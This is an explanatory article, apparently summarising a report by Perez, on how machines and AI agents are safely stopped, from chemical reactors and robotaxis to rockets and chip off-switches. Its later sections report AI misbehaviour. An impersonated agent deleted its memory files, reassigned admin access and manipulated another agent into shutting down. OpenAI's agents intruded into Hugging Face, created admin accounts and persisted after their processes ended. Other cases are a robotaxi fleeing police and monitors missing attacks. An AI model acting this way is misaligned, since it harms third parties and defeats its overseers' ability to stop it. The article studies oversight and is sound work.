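Some parts of a chemical plant keep others under control, so operators can't safely switch everything off at the same time. For example, a reactor might hold 5,000 kg of a mixture that gives off 500 kW of heat, which a pump removes by circulating cooling water. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. With a heat capacity of 3 kJ per kilogram per degree, the mixture begins to warm at 2°C a minute.

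Heat also makes the reaction faster. If its speed doubles with every 10°C, the first 10 degrees take 3.6 minutes, the next 10 take 1.8 minutes and the 10 after that take 0.9. With these invented figures, the temperature would rise without limit within about seven minutes unless the ingredients ran out first.

A safe shutdown closes the feed valve, keeps the pump running until the mixture has cooled, and only then cuts the power. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Plants automate much of it with sensors, control logic and valves that act when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement, losing power also drives the plant towards its safe state. For example, one spring can shut the feed valve while another opens a tank of cooling water above the reactor.

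Operators can also make the reactor easier to stop by adding one ingredient slowly. This leaves less of it unreacted at any moment, so less heat can build up after a stop, but each batch takes longer.

None of this helps if nobody recognises the danger or if the shutdown system itself is compromised. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed liquid, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. In 2017, at a petrochemical plant reportedly in Saudi Arabia, investigators found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers that make an emergency shutdown possible. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a fail-safe shutdown.

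### Stopping one train on a busy line

Stopping one train changes what is safe for others. Signals normally admit only one train at a time to each stretch of track, so a halted train holds up those behind it, and a following train may hit it if the signals fail to protect it. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book that required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard a charge go off and saw no further signal had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal.

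False stops also delay other trains on the line. The English train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each.

The effect of a passenger alarm on the London Underground depends on where the train is. On the Central line, pulling the handle applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency more easily. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) describes a case where this design left a train in a bad place.

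On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train as it was leaving Holland Park. A passenger pulled the alarm, and the train stopped after about five metres with part of its front car in the tunnel. The doors stayed locked. When a train stops partly in a tunnel, the driver must investigate and follow a special procedure before opening any doors, because passengers could otherwise step out beside the tunnel wall and touch a live rail.

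The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong and thought he heard passengers shouting about a fight, when they were shouting about a fire. He left his cab to investigate without making an announcement to the whole train. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, passengers began climbing out between the cars and over safety barriers onto the platform. Around 13 people, including children, got out this way. A manager opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the other doors at the platform a minute later.

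The fire brigade found no fire and nobody reported an injury, but the stop closed the westbound line for 19 minutes and left another train stuck in the tunnel behind. The alarm is designed to avoid stranding passengers in this way.

The alarm system treated a train with one car in the tunnel as being at the platform, but the door rules didn't. If the train had stopped five metres earlier, the driver could have opened the doors without the special procedure. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2024) describes a similar incident ten years later, in which a train stopped with two cars in the tunnel and four at the platform. Around 100 of its roughly 500 passengers got themselves out.

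### When a stopped car moves again

A car can usually stop in seconds, but it may then block a lane of fast traffic. Designers of automated cars therefore often program them to pull over after a minor collision. On 2 October 2023, this manoeuvre badly injured a woman in San Francisco.

A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which hit her too. According to Cruise, the taxi classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging her. According to Luu's notes on a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the taxi had already stopped after hitting her, then started moving again with her underneath.

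Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a technical analysis in which the consultancy Exponent blamed three errors. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Pulling over might have been right after a side impact with nobody under the car.

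The manoeuvre was still too risky. Suppose that dragging someone is a thousand times as harmful as blocking the lane. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and hasn't located her can't establish that the chance is that low. A simple rule to stay put after any contact with a pedestrian until a person has checked would have prevented the second injury without requiring the car to locate her. The drawback is that the car would sometimes block a road unnecessarily.

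### When a whole fleet waits

The harm from waiting can be large when many cars wait at once, as Waymo, another robotaxi company, found in San Francisco. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait at the junction and ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened signals across nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

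Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests to remote staff rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Congestion and other ordinary causes account for some of these stops, so the total overstates the number at dark signals.

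Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from the waiting, which is harmless for one car but adds up across a fleet. If remote staff can answer 90 requests a minute, they keep up with 80 a minute, but at 100 the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than three minutes. A power failure raises the number of requests suddenly because hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once.

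Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free certain cars before the rest could move. Waymo shut down its fleet in sequence, telling cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to depots in waves. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often.

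### Keeping a safe stop within reach

The more freely a machine can move, the more states it can be in from which it can't stop safely. A bolted-down robot arm can safely lose power in almost any position. A humanoid robot would fall if it lost power while standing, and when running it can't stop within one step. A car can stop almost anywhere, but whether it should depends on whether anyone is under it and what is behind it.

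The designer can keep the machine out of states from which it can't stop safely. A humanoid might move slowly enough that it can always stop within one step, and a reactor might be fed slowly. A planner can check before each move that a safe stop would still be possible afterwards. This check has to be an explicit limit, because the goal of delivering a parcel quickly doesn't rule out running down a staircase. But the limit also blocks some actions that would have gone well.

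If a machine isn't safe with everything shut off, part of it has to keep running after someone presses the stop button. That part, such as a balance controller, a coolant pump or a locomotive, then needs its own protection from faults and from well-meaning people who switch it off. Aircraft designers have no other choice, because something has to keep flying the plane until it lands.

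## Shutting a machine down over a communications link

An operator in another building can't press a machine's emergency button and has to send a stop command by radio, phone network or internet. Drones, rockets and many software agents work out of their operators' reach, so a remote command is often the only way a person can stop them.

A remote stop takes six steps. Someone notices a danger, decides to stop the machine, and sends the command. The machine then authenticates the command (checks that the sender is entitled to give it), executes it, and confirms that it has stopped. Software can perform any of the human steps.

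### How delay turns into distance

The machine keeps moving during most of these steps. The table uses invented but plausible times for a delivery van that is monitored by a remote supervisor, travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s².

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor notices the danger | 2.0 s | 30 m |
| Supervisor decides to stop the van | 1.5 s | 22.5 m |
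| Command crosses the network | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Van authenticates the command | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Brakes engage | 0.15 s | 2.25 m |
| Van brakes to a halt | 3.0 s | 22.5 m |
| Total | 7.0 s | 82.5 m |

The network, the authentication and the brake mechanism together take 0.5 s, during which the van travels 7.5 m. Even a perfect link would save less than that. A sensor on the van that detected the danger and decided to brake within half a second would save 45 m, but only if it assessed the situation correctly.

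The decision can take far longer than 1.5 s when the person who sees the danger isn't allowed to act on it. Perez reports that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California began requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. But people with the authority to stop something don't always use it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to break off every one.

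If the supervisor sends a stop command and hears nothing back, it can't tell whether the command was lost and the van is still moving, or the van stopped and its reply was lost. The sensible response is to send the command again. This is harmless if the command means "be stopped", but if it toggles the power, the second copy would restart a van that had already stopped. Repetition is also less reliable when losses come in runs, as they tend to. If one message in ten went missing at random, three copies would all be lost only once in a thousand times, but a van in a tunnel would miss all three.

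### When the link goes silent

If a machine keeps running after it loses contact with its operator, nobody can stop it remotely until the link returns. A machine that stops when it loses contact uses the link as a dead man's switch, like the handle or pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. The operator's equipment sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, several times a second, and the machine stops itself if none arrives for a set time T. It therefore also stops if the operator's computer crashes or someone cuts a cable, either of which would block an ordinary stop command.

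Stopping whenever the signal is lost works for the hospital robot, which can halt in the corridor. It works for a drone only if the drone can land or fly back to its base without the link.

Someone who wants to interfere with a machine can exploit it whether it is designed to stop or to carry on when it loses its signal. A jammer, which drowns out a radio signal with noise, will halt every machine in range that is designed to stop, and it will keep an operator from halting one that is designed to carry on. A company whose delivery robots are likely to attract pranksters may prefer that they carry on, but for a heavy vehicle that could be used as a weapon, stopping is probably less dangerous.

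### How long to wait

Radio links drop out briefly all the time, so a machine that stopped at the first missed heartbeat would stop constantly. If it waits too long, it runs unsupervised after a real failure. The best waiting time balances the two costs:

1. Harmless gaps in the signal occur at a rate of λ a day and last τ seconds on average. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the share that last longer than T is e^(−T/τ).
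2. Each of those longer gaps causes a false stop, which costs C. False stops therefore cost λC e^(−T/τ) a day.
3. Real failures, in which the machine ought to stop, occur at a rate of m a day. The machine runs on for T seconds after each one and does harm h per second, which costs mhT a day.
4. The total daily cost is λC e^(−T/τ) + mhT. Its slope is −(λC/τ)e^(−T/τ) + mh, and the cost is lowest where the slope is zero.
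5. Solving for T gives **T = τ ln(λC/(τmh))**.

If λC is smaller than τmh, the formula gives a negative number, and the machine should stop at the first missed heartbeat.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that there are 10 harmless gaps a day with a mean length of 2 s, that a false stop costs 1 unit, and that a real failure happens once in 100 days and does 1 unit of harm per second. Then T = 2 ln 500, or about 12 s. If the harm is 10 units per second, T = 2 ln 50, or about 8 s. The total daily cost for several waiting times is:

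| Waiting time | Daily cost if h = 1 | Daily cost if h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3.70 | 3.88 |
| 7.8 s | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 12.4 s | 0.14 | 1.26 |
| 30 s | 0.30 | 3.00 |

The machine waits only about 5 s less when the harm is ten times as great, because the harm enters the formula through a logarithm, so a rough estimate of the harm is enough for a reasonable answer. The length of the gaps matters much more. If the mean gap lasts 4 s and h is 1, the best waiting time rises from 12 s to 22 s, and the machine runs unsupervised for nearly twice as long after each failure. Spending money on a better link may improve safety more than spending it on a precise estimate of the harm.

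The machine can also wait longer before stopping completely if it slows down while the link is silent. If it slows enough to do a tenth as much harm per second, it can wait about 17 s.

The formula assumes that gaps in the link become steadily rarer as they get longer. That isn't true for a vehicle that passes through the same tunnel every day and loses the link for perhaps 40 s each time. Waiting 12 s instead of 8 s wouldn't prevent that false stop, and the designer would do better to program the tunnel's location into the vehicle. The formula also assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate, which isn't true of rockets.

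### Destroying a rocket in flight

Stopping a rocket means breaking it up or cutting its thrust before it can reach a populated area. For decades, an officer on the ground watched tracking data and, if the rocket strayed too far, sent a radio command that set off explosives on board. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) lists the equipment a rocket needed for this, including at least two command receivers, redundant batteries, and a data link that reported the receivers' status to the ground.

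Ground staff have three to five seconds to abort a rocket flight, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an article that promotes a supplier of the newer equipment. Sending the command takes part of that time, which leaves the officer about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. A hasty decision can destroy a rocket unnecessarily.

Launch ranges have therefore been moving the decision to destroy a rocket onto the rocket itself. Herman's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* describes an independent unit that compares data from satellite navigation and motion sensors with rules safety analysts wrote before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule that calls for destruction, the unit sets off the explosives on its own. SpaceX made the first operational flight with this system on 19 February 2017.

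Removing the officer from the process saves 3 to 5 seconds, according to slides published by the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2019). At 500 m/s, a rocket travels 1.5 to 2.5 km in that time. The range can move its safety boundary outwards by a similar distance, so a rocket that drifts slightly off course but recovers has a better chance of surviving. The faster stop gives the rocket more freedom of action, as good brakes do for the delivery robot.

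There were reasons for the change besides speed. A ground transmitter loses contact when the rocket drops below the horizon, while an on-board unit stays with the rocket. Several units can also work at once, which matters when a company lands two or three boosters together. The system is also cheaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* quotes a commander's estimate that a launch uses about 16 range systems when destruction is commanded from the ground, compared with about five when the decision is made on board. Defense Daily reports that the American ranges will support the older method for existing test programs until 1 October 2030, after which programs that still need it will have to provide it themselves.

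Rockets also have a version of the heartbeat problem, because a ground crew that loses all tracking data can't tell whether the rocket is flying normally or heading for a town. The US rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses* require analysts to calculate the shortest time a rocket under thrust could take to go from normal flight to a position where its debris would be dangerous. The crew must destroy the rocket before that time runs out, unless the data come back or the rocket has reached a stage of flight that the analysts consider safe. The harm from waiting is roughly zero until the deadline and enormous after it, so the best waiting time is close to the deadline and the average length of a gap in the data hardly matters. An on-board program described by Tech Briefs applies a similar "green-time" rule, which limits how long the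 rocket may fly without valid data and updates the limit from the rocket's current motion.

The balance between missed and false stops changes when there are people aboard. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that designers of uncrewed systems worry mostly about a failure to destroy the rocket, so many unrecoverable errors in the safety system itself lead to destruction. On a crewed flight, no single fault must be able to destroy the vehicle, and the system may have to delay the explosion so that the crew can escape. Software that is safe for the public on a cargo flight could therefore kill astronauts if reused unchanged on a crewed one.

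### Forty seconds on Starship

On 20 April 2023, during the first flight of SpaceX's Starship with its Super Heavy booster, the rocket left its planned path, lost altitude and began to tumble. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023), the American aviation regulator, wrote that the rocket's on-board system issued a destruct command and that Starship broke up "after an unexpected delay".

The delay lasted about 40 seconds, which SpaceX head Elon Musk called "way too long", according to the Texas news site MyRGV (2023). A rocket moving at 500 m/s would travel 20 km in that time, far more than the distance gained by removing the officer.

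The command itself seems to have worked. According to SpaceX's account, reposted by Tesla Oracle, all the detonators fired as expected, and the vehicle broke up 237 seconds after ignition. Foust's *Starship after the dust settles* quotes Musk's explanation that "we need more detonation cord" to break open the tanks, particularly at high altitude. Foust writes that controllers sent the command, but the FAA and SpaceX both attribute it to the on-board system.

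Starship's first flight shows why the last two steps of a remote stop need separate checks. A signal that the detonators had fired would have been accurate for 40 seconds while the rocket was still in one piece. To confirm that a machine has stopped, an operator has to measure its motion, or whatever else made it dangerous. The 63 corrective actions that followed the flight included further analysis and testing of the safety system, which SpaceX said it had enhanced and requalified. MyRGV, citing the FAA, reports that the on-board system triggered again on Starship's second flight, this time in accordance with the flight safety rules.

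### Anyone who can forge the command

A remote stop gives control of the machine to anyone who can produce a convincing command. For rockets that can be destroyed by a command from the ground, the US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile limit how long the ground transmitter's carrier signal may drop out, since an unauthorised transmitter could otherwise capture the system. The rules also require the ground command system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999. Moving the decision on board removes the radio command that an attacker could forge, but they might still tamper with the onboard rules before launch or feed the rocket false satellite signals.

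Most modern links use cryptography. The operator and the machine share a secret key. Each command carries a number, which goes up by one each time, and a code calculated from the key and the rest of the message. The machine rejects any command with the wrong code. It also rejects any command whose number it has already seen, because otherwise someone could record a genuine stop command and play it back later.

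Every such check makes it more likely that a machine will keep running when it should be stopped, since a person with a good reason to stop it may not have the key. Perez gives the example of a connected oven that overheats under an AI agent's control while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. He also says that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

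If a false stop does little harm, the designer can let anyone stop the machine and require authorisation only to restart it. This rule would suit the hospital robot but would be terrible for a nuclear missile.

### The debate over destroying nuclear missiles in flight

The United States fits its ballistic missiles with destruct systems for test flights but not when they are on alert with nuclear warheads. In 1990, the physicist Sherman Frankel argued in the journal *Science & Global Security* that armed missiles should have them too. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a government that discovers an accidental or unauthorised launch during that time has no way to call the missile back.

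The main objection to destruct codes is that an enemy who obtained them could destroy the missiles after a genuine launch. Even a suspicion that an enemy had the codes would weaken deterrence, because the missiles deter an attack only if both sides expect them to arrive. Supporters can answer that governments already protect launch codes and could protect destruct codes the same way, with a different code for each missile. A thief who stole one code could then destroy only one missile. Separate codes would help less if the thief copied the whole list or found a flaw in the receiver, since every missile would presumably use the same design.

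Deciding what a machine should do when it loses contact is especially hard for missiles. An enemy could use a jammer to defeat a missile that destroyed itself on losing contact, so the missile would have to carry on, even though jamming could then block a genuine recall. Leaders who believed they could change their minds might also launch more readily on an uncertain warning. The case for a recall system depends on whether an unauthorised launch is more likely than a compromise of the codes, and outsiders have little evidence about either.

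### Tractors that a distant server can lock

Manufacturers of ordinary equipment have accepted the risk that the missile forces refused to take. In May 2022, CNN reported, citing an unnamed local contact, that Russian troops had stolen nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines were taken more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them because of a remote lock.

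Few people would object to that use of the lock, but a farmer whose harvester has one depends on the company to keep its servers secure and to judge well when to lock a machine. An intruder who gained control of the locking system might immobilise thousands of machines in the week of the harvest, whereas a thief with a stolen ignition key can take only one. Proposals for off-switches in AI chips raise the same question of who would control them.

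### An agent that obeyed a stranger

AI agents add another weakness, because many take orders in ordinary language and judge from the conversation who is speaking. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of such agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run system commands, and each had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it.

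A researcher asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number hadn't changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation there, including the suspicions it had recorded, and it accepted the researcher as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages. The study's summary says that Ash complied with a request to shut down, although a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing to. The researcher also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its name and reassign administrative access.

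Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to it in memory, then secretly edited the document. One amendment created an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. When reminded of the day, Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent named Flux to get it to shut down. A forged shutdown request can therefore come from an agent that has itself been deceived. ShutdownMod, a test of how AI models respond to being stopped, also includes forged requests.

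Ash's reports about itself did not prove that it had stopped, just as the firing of Starship's detonators did not prove that the rocket's flight had ended. In a separate incident, a researcher demanded that Ash leave the server, and Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it replied again whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to ignore messages or stop its own processing.

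Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it can check the ID in every channel. They note that this works only on platforms that have such an ID. These agents can also edit their own instructions, so a stranger who deceived one by some other route might get it to replace the owner's ID. It would be safer for the harness to check the sender's credentials and then end the agent's process itself. Because the model would not decide whether the command was genuine, nobody could talk it into or out of a shutdown.

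## Shutting down software agents that run in many places

Ending an agent's process is enough when everything the agent needs is on one machine, but most business agents depend on several companies' equipment. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's harness runs on a server rented from a cloud provider. It sends text to a model on an AI developer's servers and turns some of the text it gets back into emails and bank payments. Only the developer can switch off those servers, but it has no power to close the company's bank account.

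The table lists what someone could switch off, with rough estimates of how long each takes.

| What to switch off | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else halts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI developer | Seconds for one account, perhaps hours for everyone | Other customers' work, unless the developer can cut off one account | The harness and any actions already under way |
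| Harness | The company using the agent | Seconds | Other jobs in the same program | Copies and sub-agents on other servers |
| Accounts and credentials | The company and the services that issue them | Seconds to hours | People and programs that share the account | The agent, which may try another account |
| Network access | The company or its cloud provider | Seconds | Other traffic from the same servers | The agent's work inside the network |
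| Servers | Cloud provider | Minutes | Other programs on the same machines | Copies elsewhere, and the model |
| Chips | Data centre operator | Seconds, by cutting the power | Everything that runs on them | Everything on other hardware |

Perez makes a similar list and concludes that no single shutdown stops the whole system. If the developer cuts off the model, the harness can keep retrying or switch to another developer's model. If the company shuts down the harness, the cloud platform may start it again, because many platforms automatically restart a program that seems to have crashed.

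Perez also explains why ordinary measures can work even if the model doesn't cooperate. The model only produces text, which has no effect until the harness acts on it. Closing an account therefore works whatever the model writes, provided the agent can't reopen it or get another.

Revoking credentials is often a good first move because it works even when nobody can find the agent. But many services issue temporary keys that stay valid until they expire. If a key lasts an hour and the company revokes the agent's access at a random moment, the agent can keep using the key for half an hour on average. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, and a separate identity for each agent so that revoking its access doesn't lock out the person who launched it. But if keys are very short-lived, every agent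 stops when the service that renews them is down for longer than a key lasts.

Some companies sell these measures as a package. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true of credentials the product has a record of.

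### A payment that has already gone

Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and pays a supplier £40,000 instead of £4,000. The model writes the instruction at 10:00:00, the harness sends it to the bank at 10:00:01, and the bank makes the payment at 10:00:02. An operator can prevent the payment by ending the harness before 10:00:01. At 10:00:05, the operator can end the harness, cut off the model, revoke every credential and unplug the server, but the supplier will still have the £40,000, and the company will have to ask the bank or the supplier to return the money.

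If the agent had scheduled the payment for the next morning, the company could still cancel it, but only if someone knew about it. The harness's log would probably show the payment, but Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt such logs.

A badly timed stop can also make an agent pay an invoice twice. If the operator ends the harness after it sends the payment instruction but before it records sending it, the agent may send the instruction again after a restart. Programmers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the bank reject duplicates.

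The company could also ask the bank to hold the agent's payments for an hour, so that people have time to cancel a mistake. The delay matters little when the agent pays invoices that are due in 30 days, but it would make an agent that trades shares nearly useless.

If an agent is doing routine work, it makes sense to shut it down in stages, like a chemical plant. The operator blocks new actions, lets those under way finish or reverses them, saves the log, and only then ends the process. If the agent is attacking someone else's computers, the operator should cut its network access at once, even if that leaves some actions unfinished.

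### Ten days to shut down OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped a break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters report summarised in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

Hugging Face wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails, which are meant to keep attackers from using the models, blocked much of the defensive work. The team then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

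The following timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
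| 13 July | The agents modify a private code repository at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it soon stops the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and links the two incidents |
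| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the family of research models involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version of the model that it had missed |

OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems at least a week before OpenAI learned that they were involved. The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI identified, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

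The shutdown took ten days from the alert on 19 July, partly because the agents had created things that would remain after their own processes ended. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disabled 311 software repositories they were using to exchange messages. Agents in a separate test had found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the existing credentials would not have been enough while that key still worked.

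OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to an alert. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

A pause by default would help most when nobody is sure what an alert means. It might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because staff had investigated that alert and could have dismissed it as a false alarm. Monitors also miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and that the monitor caught eight of the 40 every time and missed half of the 40 every time.

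### Withdrawing a model from everyone

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline much faster, but the shutdown affected far more people than the government's order required. As Perez recounts, Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

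Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block a known way around the safeguards.

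Anthropic could act quickly because it controlled access to the models. If it had published the models' weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run them, the order could not have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

For an American customer, the withdrawal was a false stop that lasted up to 19 days. A narrower stop would have required Anthropic to collect proof of nationality from its users in advance, which takes effort and reduces users' privacy somewhat. A developer that wants to cut off one country, one customer or one type of request has to build that ability before an emergency. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about whether any stop was justified. The government cited the method of bypassing the safeguards but published no specific finding. Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable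 abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

### What stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

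In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody and nothing interrupted the system. Perez didn't count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, it continued its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

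| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972, and found none that were impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it, or the technical means didn't exist.

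| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Total | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The study contains little evidence about software agents. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, either authority or technical means were missing in 35 incidents, and technical means were missing in 30 of those. Of the 30, fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Perez found only two cases in the whole set in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

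The 80% figure is also weaker evidence about AI in general than it seems, because a stop that prevents all harm is less likely to make the news. Suppose people stop 700 of 1,000 dangerous episodes in time, and the database records only a tenth of those successes but all 300 failures. It would then contain 370 incidents, 81% of them with no stop, even though people had stopped 70% of the episodes. The database does include some near harms, but nobody knows how many.

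The finding about missing authority depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted these as cases of missing authority, but he recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher might classify many of them as technical. The two AI models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether stopping it was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

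### Off-switches in chips

Some researchers want to build a way to stop AI into the chips themselves. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips with a security module that lets the chip run only while it holds a valid licence, which expires unless someone renews it. Perez describes a similar proposal by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, in which the chip's firmware needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

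A licence works like the heartbeat signal that keeps a remote machine running, but it is probably renewed much less often. If licences last a week and a regulator decides at a random moment to stop renewing them, the chips keep running for another three and a half days on average, which is longer than the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. Hourly licences would cut the average to half an hour, but if the licensing service failed for more than an hour, every chip that depends on it would shut down.

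Withholding a licence to stop one agent can also disrupt service for other users, because the chips that run a popular model serve many customers at once. It would be most useful when other measures can't stop the agent, such as when a thief has copied a model's weights and is running them on servers the developer doesn't control.

Even there, it would work only if the thief's chips had the mechanism. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says today's systems would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. Existing export controls don't achieve this, because they govern who can acquire a chip, not how it is used afterwards. Perez also points out that making a licence lapse by default doesn't settle who decides whether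 to renew it, or on what evidence.

### The law on stopping AI

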